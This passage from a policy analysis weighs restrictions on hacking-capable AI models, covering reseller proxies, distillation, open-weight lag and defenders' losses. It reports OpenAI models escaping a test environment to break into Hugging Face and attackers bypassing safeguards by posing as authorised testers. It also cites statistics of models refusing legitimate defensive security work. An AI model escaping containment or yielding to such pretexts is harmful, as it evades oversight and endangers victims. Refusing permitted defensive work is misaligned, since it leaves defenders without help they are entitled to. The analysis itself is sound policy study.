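The European Union has more explicit powers over general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office can demand information and documents from a developer and evaluate a model, including with the help of independent experts. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. RUSI contrasts the published legal basis of the EU's testing powers with the classified threshold in the American order.

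The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give independent testers "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. Unlike an export control, the EU powers are meant to protect people in Europe from a model's risks, whoever causes them, and they do not depend on showing that a foreign intelligence service might be among the users.

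## Whether restrictions stop a determined state

Export orders, vetting and company bans apply to the developer. A state-linked group that wants the model, or one like it, can buy access from a reseller, use a Chinese model with some abilities copied from it, download a free alternative, get a model from its own government, or steal access. The restrictions delay the group only until it gets a good enough model by the quickest of these routes.

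### Resellers and proxies

A "transfer station" is a server outside China that forwards a customer's requests to an American model and returns the answers. Anthropic sees only an account in a permitted country. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN, according to Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026), which summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Brokers open accounts in bulk, other businesses rent out foreign phone numbers, and specialists study how Anthropic detects abuse. Resellers sell access on Taobao, a large online marketplace. Each business handles only a step or two, so closing an account does little damage to the rest of the network, and a new proxy appears within hours.

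The sellers make little effort to hide. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). The total size of the trade is uncertain. Markovic (2026) gives one figure in the headline, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but also gives a count of just over 10,800.

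A country ban does not necessarily make the model more expensive in China, because resellers charge much less than Anthropic does. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found that the ten cheapest relays sold access at median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Prices that low probably depend on fraud, such as opening many accounts to collect free credit, so a developer that stopped the fraud would also make it harder for the resellers' customers to get access.

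A well-organised buyer may be able to get past a country ban within weeks. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in a September advisory that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot added the data after Kimi K3's launch, it got past Anthropic's ban in under 37 days, and the export order had kept Fable 5 offline for about half of that time. Some Chinese companies also have software that automatically switches to another access route when a developer blocks one.

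A proxy gets a hacker past a country ban but not past the model's safeguards, so the hacker still needs a jailbreak or a harmless-looking request. Resellers can also sell access only to models their own accounts can use. Ordinary accounts do not include Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was unavailable to resellers during the June shutdown. Whoever runs a proxy can read what passes through it, so an intelligence service would be unwise to send its target lists through someone else's, although it could easily run its own.

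### Copying a model's abilities

Distillation is a slower route, but a hacking group can let others do the work and wait for the resulting model. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese models that match Mythos's hacking skills would make intrusions faster and harder to detect for groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has infiltrated American critical infrastructure.

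The copy may also be easier to misuse than the original. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability with weaker limits on its use. In any case, the safety classifiers stay on the American developer's servers.

However, a company can only copy the answers it gets. If Fable 5's safeguards block requests to write exploits, the distiller collects few examples of exploit writing. This might be one reason Kimi K3 was weak at it, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible explanation. In July, the British and American testing institutes reported that they had given models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models, with their outer safeguards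 switched off, ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

If this explanation is right, safeguards on a hosted model keep some hacking skill out of its copies as well as its answers. The benefit did not last long here, because Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking.

### Free models and how far behind they are

The Chinese company Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the US order, and published the weights three days later. Within a week, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, reported that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude at finding one type of flaw.

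The flaw is that a web application shows a user's record to anyone who changes the number in the address, without checking that the record belongs to them. Semgrep gave several models the same instructions and the code of real open-source applications, then calculated an F1 score for each, which is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and cost about $0.17 per flaw found. Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent scored 20%.

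Semgrep acknowledges that this result comes from one run on one task. The models also ran inside different software, which greatly affects their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 61% inside Semgrep's own product, which lists the places worth checking and directs the model to them. Semgrep sells that product and so has an interest in showing that the software matters, but the claim is plausible. It suggests that a group with good programmers can gain more from better tools around a model than from a better model.

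The test also did not include Mythos, despite the article's title. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did include it, and there GLM-5.2 looked much weaker. On the same Chrome flaws, scored by how far each exploit got, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. So in June a state-linked group could download a reasonable substitute for finding simple flaws, but not for writing the hardest exploits.

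GLM-5.2's safeguards would not have been much of an obstacle. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Anyone who runs it on their own machines can also remove its tendency to refuse.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag more broadly by matching each open-weight model with the earliest closed models that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attack because it has fewer tests of that kind.

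Newer open-weight models have since caught up with some of the models that worried officials in June. Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack in one of ten attempts. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on another test of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. The first closed models solved part of that test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

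When Moonshot launched the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. It also said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). That aim still allows Moonshot to release a model that matches the existing frontier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had roughly matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Removing the data evidently did not prevent this, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skills.

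*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack cost about $42, and AISI did not have to jailbreak the model. With so few attempts, a difference of one success is not meaningful, but the results are hard to reconcile with a large gap between the two models. Both failed on the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. Nobody was defending any of the networks, so a well-guarded target would presumably be harder for all of these models.

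| Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matches | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Various | 6–10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, several benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
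| Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights | AISI |

Some commentators concluded from the progress of open-weight models that withholding Mythos had become pointless. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that these models were already extremely useful for many offensive tasks. They were, but Kimi K3's failures on the Chrome flaws in July show that they still could not do the hardest work, so the debate was in effect about a lead of several months in that work.

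The lag could grow again if fewer developers publish their best weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes the US and Chinese governments as both preparing to restrict open-weight models. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. A group that doesn't want to run its own model can still choose a hosted one with weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold.

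### A state's own models

The Chinese government may not have to wait for anyone to publish weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test the model's safety, because it had become better at finding and exploiting flaws. During such a delay, outsiders can't download the model, but a government with enough influence over the developer could ask for a copy. CNAS reports that China's security services have already adopted models from DeepSeek and other domestic developers.

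Nobody has shown that Chinese intelligence has a private model as good as the best American ones, and there is weak evidence that it doesn't. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, and so did the Chinese hackers whose Hong Kong servers Hunt.io found. According to SC Media, the second group used AI to rework exploits and create phishing pages, and its targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. Neither group would have had much reason to risk exposure to an American company if its government could give it something better. But a government might well reserve a private model for its best teams, which are less likely to be caught.

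The published lag of open-weight models is therefore the longest the Chinese state would have to wait for a comparable model, and the wait may be shorter. No developer in Russia, Iran or North Korea is known to have a model close to the Chinese ones, so those governments depend more on what others publish, rent out or fail to protect.

### Leaks and theft

Vetted access leaves ordinary resellers with nothing to sell, but it still depends on the security of everyone who has access. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview on its first day in April belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord. According to Fortune (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where the model was located online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that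 supplies training data.

The group was interested in unreleased models and did not use Mythos for attacks. The Next Web reports that it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that it still had access when the story came out two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The hobbyists had the model before CISA did, according to Tech Brew (2026).

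An intelligence service could presumably do what these hobbyists did and keep it secret. However, the developer can end this kind of access once it notices, and until then the requests still pass through its servers. Stealing the weights would be far worse, because the thief could run the model privately and permanently remove its refusals. No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of Mythos or Fable 5.

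### What a restriction can still achieve

The main benefit of restrictions is that they give defenders time. AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", because defenders with access to the strongest models can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. This was also Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April. A delay matters more when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a group whose best model is five months behind can automate tasks only about half as long as those the leading model can complete. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, so a delay of the same length may now matter more.

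Resellers are cheap, but restriction can still hinder a group that uses them. The group has to replace accounts, tolerate interruptions and trust people whose business depends on deceiving the developer. This is a nuisance for someone asking a model to explain a piece of code, but losing access halfway could be serious for an operation that relies on one model for weeks, although a well-designed framework can switch to another model.

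Restricting the strongest model to vetted users may also keep hackers where they can be watched, because many groups will probably settle for the next best hosted model, whose developer monitors its use. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for signs of resale and copying, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and subscriptions used far more heavily than one person could manage. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that some of the trade in proxy access uses cryptocurrency, and investigators can often trace cryptocurrency payments on a public ledger. Chainalysis, which published the report, sells tools for doing so. But a proxy also helps a hacker hide, because the developer sees one account carrying the requests of many customers, most of them probably ordinary programmers.

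#### Attackers who leave the developer's view

Restrictions may backfire if they push hackers towards Chinese or open-weight models. Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the models' developers do not report misuse. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of an attack on Taiwan's government in early July. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the work as an authorised security test. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated the attack, could not determine which model they had used, so nobody could ask its developer for records or an account ban.

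State-linked groups are already moving in this direction. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek, a popular choice, as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". AI may not have caused the whole increase, and TeamT5 could not always identify the model, according to OODA Loop. Still, the groups evidently find these models good enough for much of their work.

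Lee is right that something is lost when attackers run a model on their own machines, because no one can warn the victims as Anthropic could in the 2025 campaign. His point about attribution is less convincing. Investigators have always relied mostly on servers, malware and the choice of targets, which are still available as evidence when the model is Chinese. Dream reconstructed much of the attack on Taiwan without a developer's help. After attackers used DeepSeek against a European telecom company, researchers even found the agent's transcripts on an open server. They were lucky, though, and a careful intelligence service would not leave its transcripts exposed.

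The more models a restriction covers, the more visibility into hackers' activity developers would probably lose. Withholding one model from the public while still selling access to slightly weaker hosted ones gives hackers little reason to leave monitored services. A ban on all capable American models would give them a much stronger reason to leave, and developers would lose their best source of information about the hackers.

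### Estimating the delay

As a rough rule, the useful delay is the shortest of three periods:

- the lag of the best substitute that the restriction does not cover;
- the time the group needs to get round the restriction, including finding a jailbreak if the model has safeguards;
- the time the restriction stays in force.

The table applies this to four cases, using a lag of four to seven months from the tests above.

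| Restriction | Time to get round it | Useful delay |
|---|---|---|
| Country ban on a public model like Fable 5 | Hours for an account, plus days or weeks for a jailbreak | Days to weeks |
| Vetted access with no leak | Longer than the lag | 4–7 months |
| Vetted access with a leak to the group on the first day | None | None |
| The June order against Fable 5 | Probably no way round it, since the model was off for everyone | 18 days |

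The delay from a country ban hardly depends on how far the best substitute lags behind the restricted model. Even if the lag were two years, a competent group could get an account through a proxy and start looking for a jailbreak the same day. Safeguards and monitoring determine almost all of the delay, so the developer should put its effort there. The estimate of weeks could still be too low for a group that needs a broad, reliable jailbreak of a well-defended model. If finding one took eight months, the group would do better to wait for the substitute.

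With vetted access, both the lag and the risk of a leak matter. Suppose the lag is five months, and each approved organisation has a 1% chance of letting the group in during that time. The chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 organisations (1 − 0.99^20) and about 78% with 150, roughly the number that had Mythos before the order. If a leak is equally likely at any moment until one occurs, the average delay is about four and a half months with 20 organisations and two and a half with 150. The 1% is invented, and leaks are not independent, since one contractor may serve several organisations. But the calculation shows why a government might worry about a growing list of partners even if it trusts each of them.

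For China, the lag might be shorter than the table assumes. If its intelligence services had a private model two months behind the best American models (another invented figure), even perfect vetting would delay them by only two months. The lag for everyone else could also change. Martin says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. That could mean almost any delay up to about a year.

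All these figures are for matching a particular model. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI had stronger models. A government that restricted each new leading model could therefore, in principle, keep other states several months behind for as long as the lag lasted. But it would have to keep the restrictions in force throughout, and the June order ended long before any substitute was available.

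#### Which groups lose most

Restrictions probably hurt the best state teams least, since they already have skilled staff and their own tools. They also have the means to steal access, and Chinese teams may have domestic models. A restriction could still matter to them in the hardest exploit work, where the leading American models have had the clearest advantage, but these teams also have the best chance of getting around it.

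Restrictions probably affect weaker states more. A state with few exploit writers would gain a lot from a model that can write exploits, and it is less able to steal one or keep a jailbreak working. If vetting keeps it out, it has to wait the full four to seven months for the abilities its own staff lack. In the meantime, it can use free models for planning and simpler coding, and cost is unlikely to stop it. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at the simulated company attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

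The effect of restrictions on contractors depends on what they sell. Lee describes how the group the FBI calls QTFY, whose parent company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, ran a scanning platform and a proxy network from 2018 until June 2026. Human engineers had built both systems, and the US Justice Department seized their domains in August. A contractor with its own proxy network could easily evade a country ban, and one that mostly scans for known weaknesses does not need the strongest model. A firm that sells new exploits has more to lose from vetted access, at least until a free model can write them as well.

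## What restrictions cost defenders

A programmer repairing software and a hacker breaking into it both have to find its flaws. They can start with the same request, such as asking a model to review a file for security problems, and their work differs only later. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three steps and illustrates them with a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis explains what is wrong with the code. A proof of concept demonstrates the flaw, in this case by making PHP crash. An exploit uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, in this case to run commands on someone else's server.

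Defenders need to find flaws, and they usually need to write proofs of concept too. A proof of concept shows them that a suspected flaw is real, and if it fails after the repair, they have evidence that the repair worked. But it also gives a hacker a start on an exploit, so blocking proofs of concept to stop hackers takes them away from defenders too.

### The open letter against the June order

On 14 June 2026, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the US government to lift its two-day-old order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening. SC Media later counted 126, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150.

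The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". In their view, the bypass Amazon's researchers found only let Fable 5 review code for security, which isn't an offensive ability. They added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. They wanted the government to base its rules on scientific evidence, make them through a democratic process, and restrict models no more than public safety requires. According to Defense One (2026), they also wanted developers to have "appropriate time" to fix problems.

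At least 26 of the 126 signatories were current or former heads of security and 21 were chief executives. Many sell security products. They include Joe Levy of Sophos, Anthony Bettini of VulnCheck, Feross Aboukhadijeh of Socket and Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode. Stamos is chief product officer at the security company Corridor. Some signatories, such as Abhishek Arya at Google and Aaron Grattafiori at Nvidia, work for companies in the AI business. Others, at Zoom and Adobe, protect their own companies' products. Katie Moussouris, another signatory, had read Amazon's paper because Anthropic gave it to her. Many signatories therefore had a commercial interest in AI or security tools, but those interests differed. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and might have gained from the order.

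Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other". They are at least in tension. If other models are about as good as Fable 5, defenders could have switched to one of them and lost little. The signatories also wrote that security specialists had joked about how much Fable 5 refused to do, and code reviewers don't lose much when they lose a model that refuses to review code for security problems. The claims are consistent if the bypass gave attackers nothing new but Fable 5 was still somewhat better than its competitors at ordinary repair work. In that case, losing it for 18 days did hurt defenders, but probably only modestly.

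Losing Mythos 5 was probably more serious for the organisations that had it. But as Korman pointed out, most defenders had no access to Mythos.

The signatories had a stronger argument about how developers would respond. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research", and other specialists feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. Something like this happened when Anthropic, to get the controls lifted, added a classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Platformer reports that the administration made limits on the models' cybersecurity abilities a condition of their release.

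### Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later established that the agents were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with their refusals reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the analysis in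 hours, when it would usually take days, and did so without sending any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face's disclosure is a first-hand account of safeguards refusing legitimate defensive work, but it doesn't name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, identify them as Claude Opus and Fable. Platformer also includes OpenAI's models, but the other accounts don't support that.

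Hugging Face has a business interest in open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". But the company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a caveat it had no commercial reason to add. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* gives a similar account, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

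Hugging Face's problem came from the classifiers, including their safety margin, and not from the export order, because Fable 5 had been back on sale since 1 July. Hugging Face's own monitoring still detected the break-in, but the refusals slowed the company down somewhat, and it needed enough computing power to run a large model itself. A hospital or small manufacturer in the same position might have had no such alternative.

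Vetted access might have prevented the problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, argued that no leading developer offers incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That may slightly overstate the case, since by May Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program that removes some safeguards for security professionals. But the examples Anthropic gave were looking for flaws and authorised attack testing, not investigating a break-in. Defenders would also have to apply before an attack, because approval a week into one would be of little use.

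The case changed the political argument. In June, David Sacks had faulted Anthropic for not fixing the Amazon bypass. After the case, Forlini reports, he wrote that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". By that standard, the Amazon bypass hadn't needed fixing either, because Anthropic found that a Chinese model could do the same work.

### How often models refuse defensive work

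Saebo and colleagues published a more systematic test in November 2026. They collected 430 pieces of software with known flaws and asked ten models for an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit for each, or 1,290 requests per model. Three security experts scored every proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much work it would save an attacker. A proof of concept at level 1 only shows that the flaw exists, for instance by causing a crash, while one at level 4 does what an attacker wants, or would after a trivial change. The researchers counted analyses and proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

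Seven of the models were closed and three were open-weight. Five of the closed ones (Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra) refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

| Request | Number | Label | Refused by the five strictest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and explain a flaw | 430 | Safe | From 1% to about 49%, depending on the model |
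| Proof of concept, levels 1 and 2 | 157 | Safe | All |
| Proof of concept, levels 3 and 4 | 273 | Risky | All |
| Exploit | 430 | Risky | All |

In the first row, GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 analyses, while Opus 5.5 refused about half. Both models blocked every exploit, so a developer can evidently block exploits and still let defenders look for flaws. Many of Opus 5.5's refusals therefore resulted from where Anthropic set its filters, and Anthropic could presumably allow more of that work. The problem in the second row is harder to fix because someone has to decide which proofs of concept are dangerous, and the experts disagreed on that in about one in six comparisons.

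The two other closed models refused less often, but their refusals did not follow a sensible pattern. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer proofs of concept but only 76% of the riskier ones. Opus 4.8 succeeded at 22% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, and GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded at 41%.

The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro together refused 15 of 3,870 requests. They completed 62% to 68% of the checkable safe tasks and 59% to 64% of the risky ones, the best results in both groups. Opus 5.5 was more accurate on the requests it didn't refuse, but it refused too many to match their overall results.

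Telling the model why the user needed help made little difference or made things worse. On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers added a short paragraph presenting the user as, for example, a member of the software's own security team. Depending on the story, Opus 5.5 then helped with 37% to 51% of the safe requests, down from 53%, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 21% to 51% of the risky ones, down from 55%. Developers can't rely on such explanations, because a hacker can type the same words. They need evidence from outside the conversation about who the user is, and vetting is one way to get it.

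Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once and did not test Fable or Mythos. All the flaws were already known, so a working exploit for one would often give an attacker little new. Three of the six researchers work for depthfirst, a security company. None of this is likely to explain why some models refused hundreds of safe requests while others refused almost none.

If open-weight models are good enough to make a restriction pointless against hackers, defenders can use them in place of the restricted model, so the restriction does them less harm. But a hacker who still wants the best hosted model can use stolen accounts or a reseller, while a bank has to obey the rules and may not want a Chinese open-weight model on its network.

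### The controls on encryption and intrusion software

Critics of the June order compared it with two earlier attempts to control security technology. In the early 1990s, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, recalls in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the rules separated what people could use at home from what they could share abroad. Browser makers offered Americans 128-bit keys, which take about 2^88 times as many guesses to break as the 40-bit keys they offered most foreigners. The Clinton administration loosened many of the controls later in the decade, but some browsers and websites still supported the weak settings in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force them to use those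 settings.

The comparison with export controls on encryption is fairly good in one respect, because a rule aimed at foreigners can leave a country's own partners with weaker protection. It is less useful for judging whether the rule can work. Foreign programmers could read about the mathematics of encryption and write their own software, and nobody could recall a copy once it had left the country. Anthropic can switch off a hosted model everywhere in an evening, and competitors have needed months to match it. Encryption also mainly protects its users, whereas a model that can write exploits is directly useful for attacks.

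The second, closer precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among the United States and dozens of other countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, writes for Luta Security that the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to break-ins. A researcher might have needed an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015 but dropped it after security companies protested, and the expert group eventually won exemptions for defensive work. So the worst effects Moussouris describes mostly did not happen, at least in the United States.

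Like the Wassenaar wording, the June order covered a tool that both attackers and defenders use. But the Wassenaar remedy, a legal exemption for defence, would be hard to apply to AI models. The exemption makes sense in law because a lawyer can ask what a researcher intended and whom the researcher was working for, whereas a classifier has only the text to go on. The nearest equivalent for AI models is an exemption for known users. The Wassenaar negotiators also took years to agree on their exemption, and one for a particular AI model would have to come much faster if open-weight models keep catching up within months.

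### Allies who lost access

The June order was aimed at foreign customers, so they had the least protection from it. Swire thinks it also damaged American security. Banks and software suppliers in different countries depend on each other, and hackers can enter an American network through a weaker partner abroad. "If major European banks go down, that hurts the United States," he told Scientific American.

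Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, was more worried about trust. He expected the order to discourage people from relying on American companies and leave the market to Chinese ones, which might control access in their own way. Both men were predicting future harm. Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model a month later gives Woodward's prediction some support, although the company made that choice because of refusals rather than the order.

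The lack of warning probably did additional harm. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their checks lost those checks overnight. If they had never had the model, they would have organised their work around something else. A few days' notice would have let foreign users move to another model, though it would also have given any hostile users among them time to finish what they were doing. Allies also waited longer to get Mythos 5 back, since the first exemptions went to American organisations. Anthropic had said in May that it would work with allied governments to bring more partners into Project Glasswing.

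### What a head start is worth

Delaying general release can also protect people, because repairs are slow. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), repairing a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks on average. Suppose that users then take 30 days to install the repair, and that a hacker needs three days to turn a newly found flaw into an exploit (both figures are invented). If a hacker and a defender both find the flaw on the day a model goes on sale, users are exposed for 41 days (14 + 30 − 3). If the defender gets the model and finds the same flaw 41 days earlier, users aren't exposed at all.

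Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. People without vetted access can also benefit, because Anthropic scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain it.

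The open-source results also show how slow the rest of the work is. The table compares the May counts from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), with the November counts from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

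Between those dates, Anthropic and its partners reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 outstanding reports. Anthropic's full list had almost 38,000 possible flaws. The true number of repairs is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but some have asked Anthropic to slow down. A few months' head start can't secure open-source software as a whole, so its value depends on whether maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

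Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported about five months into the project that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He also found that the dashboard showed 421 repairs, while Anthropic's detailed list showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws and whose chief executive signed the open letter, but anyone can check his comparison. The early totals of "serious" flaws are therefore probably too high. Most of the findings seem to be real, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November.

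Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers do. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 by then. This supports giving the strongest models first to organisations that maintain important software and can fix it themselves. It also suggests that governments should be cautious about restricting the weaker models that everyone else uses for repairs.

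*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". A restriction makes good use of that time only if defenders have access to the model while attackers don't. For its first two weeks, the June order kept Mythos 5 from Anthropic's vetted partners as well as from the hackers it was meant to stop.
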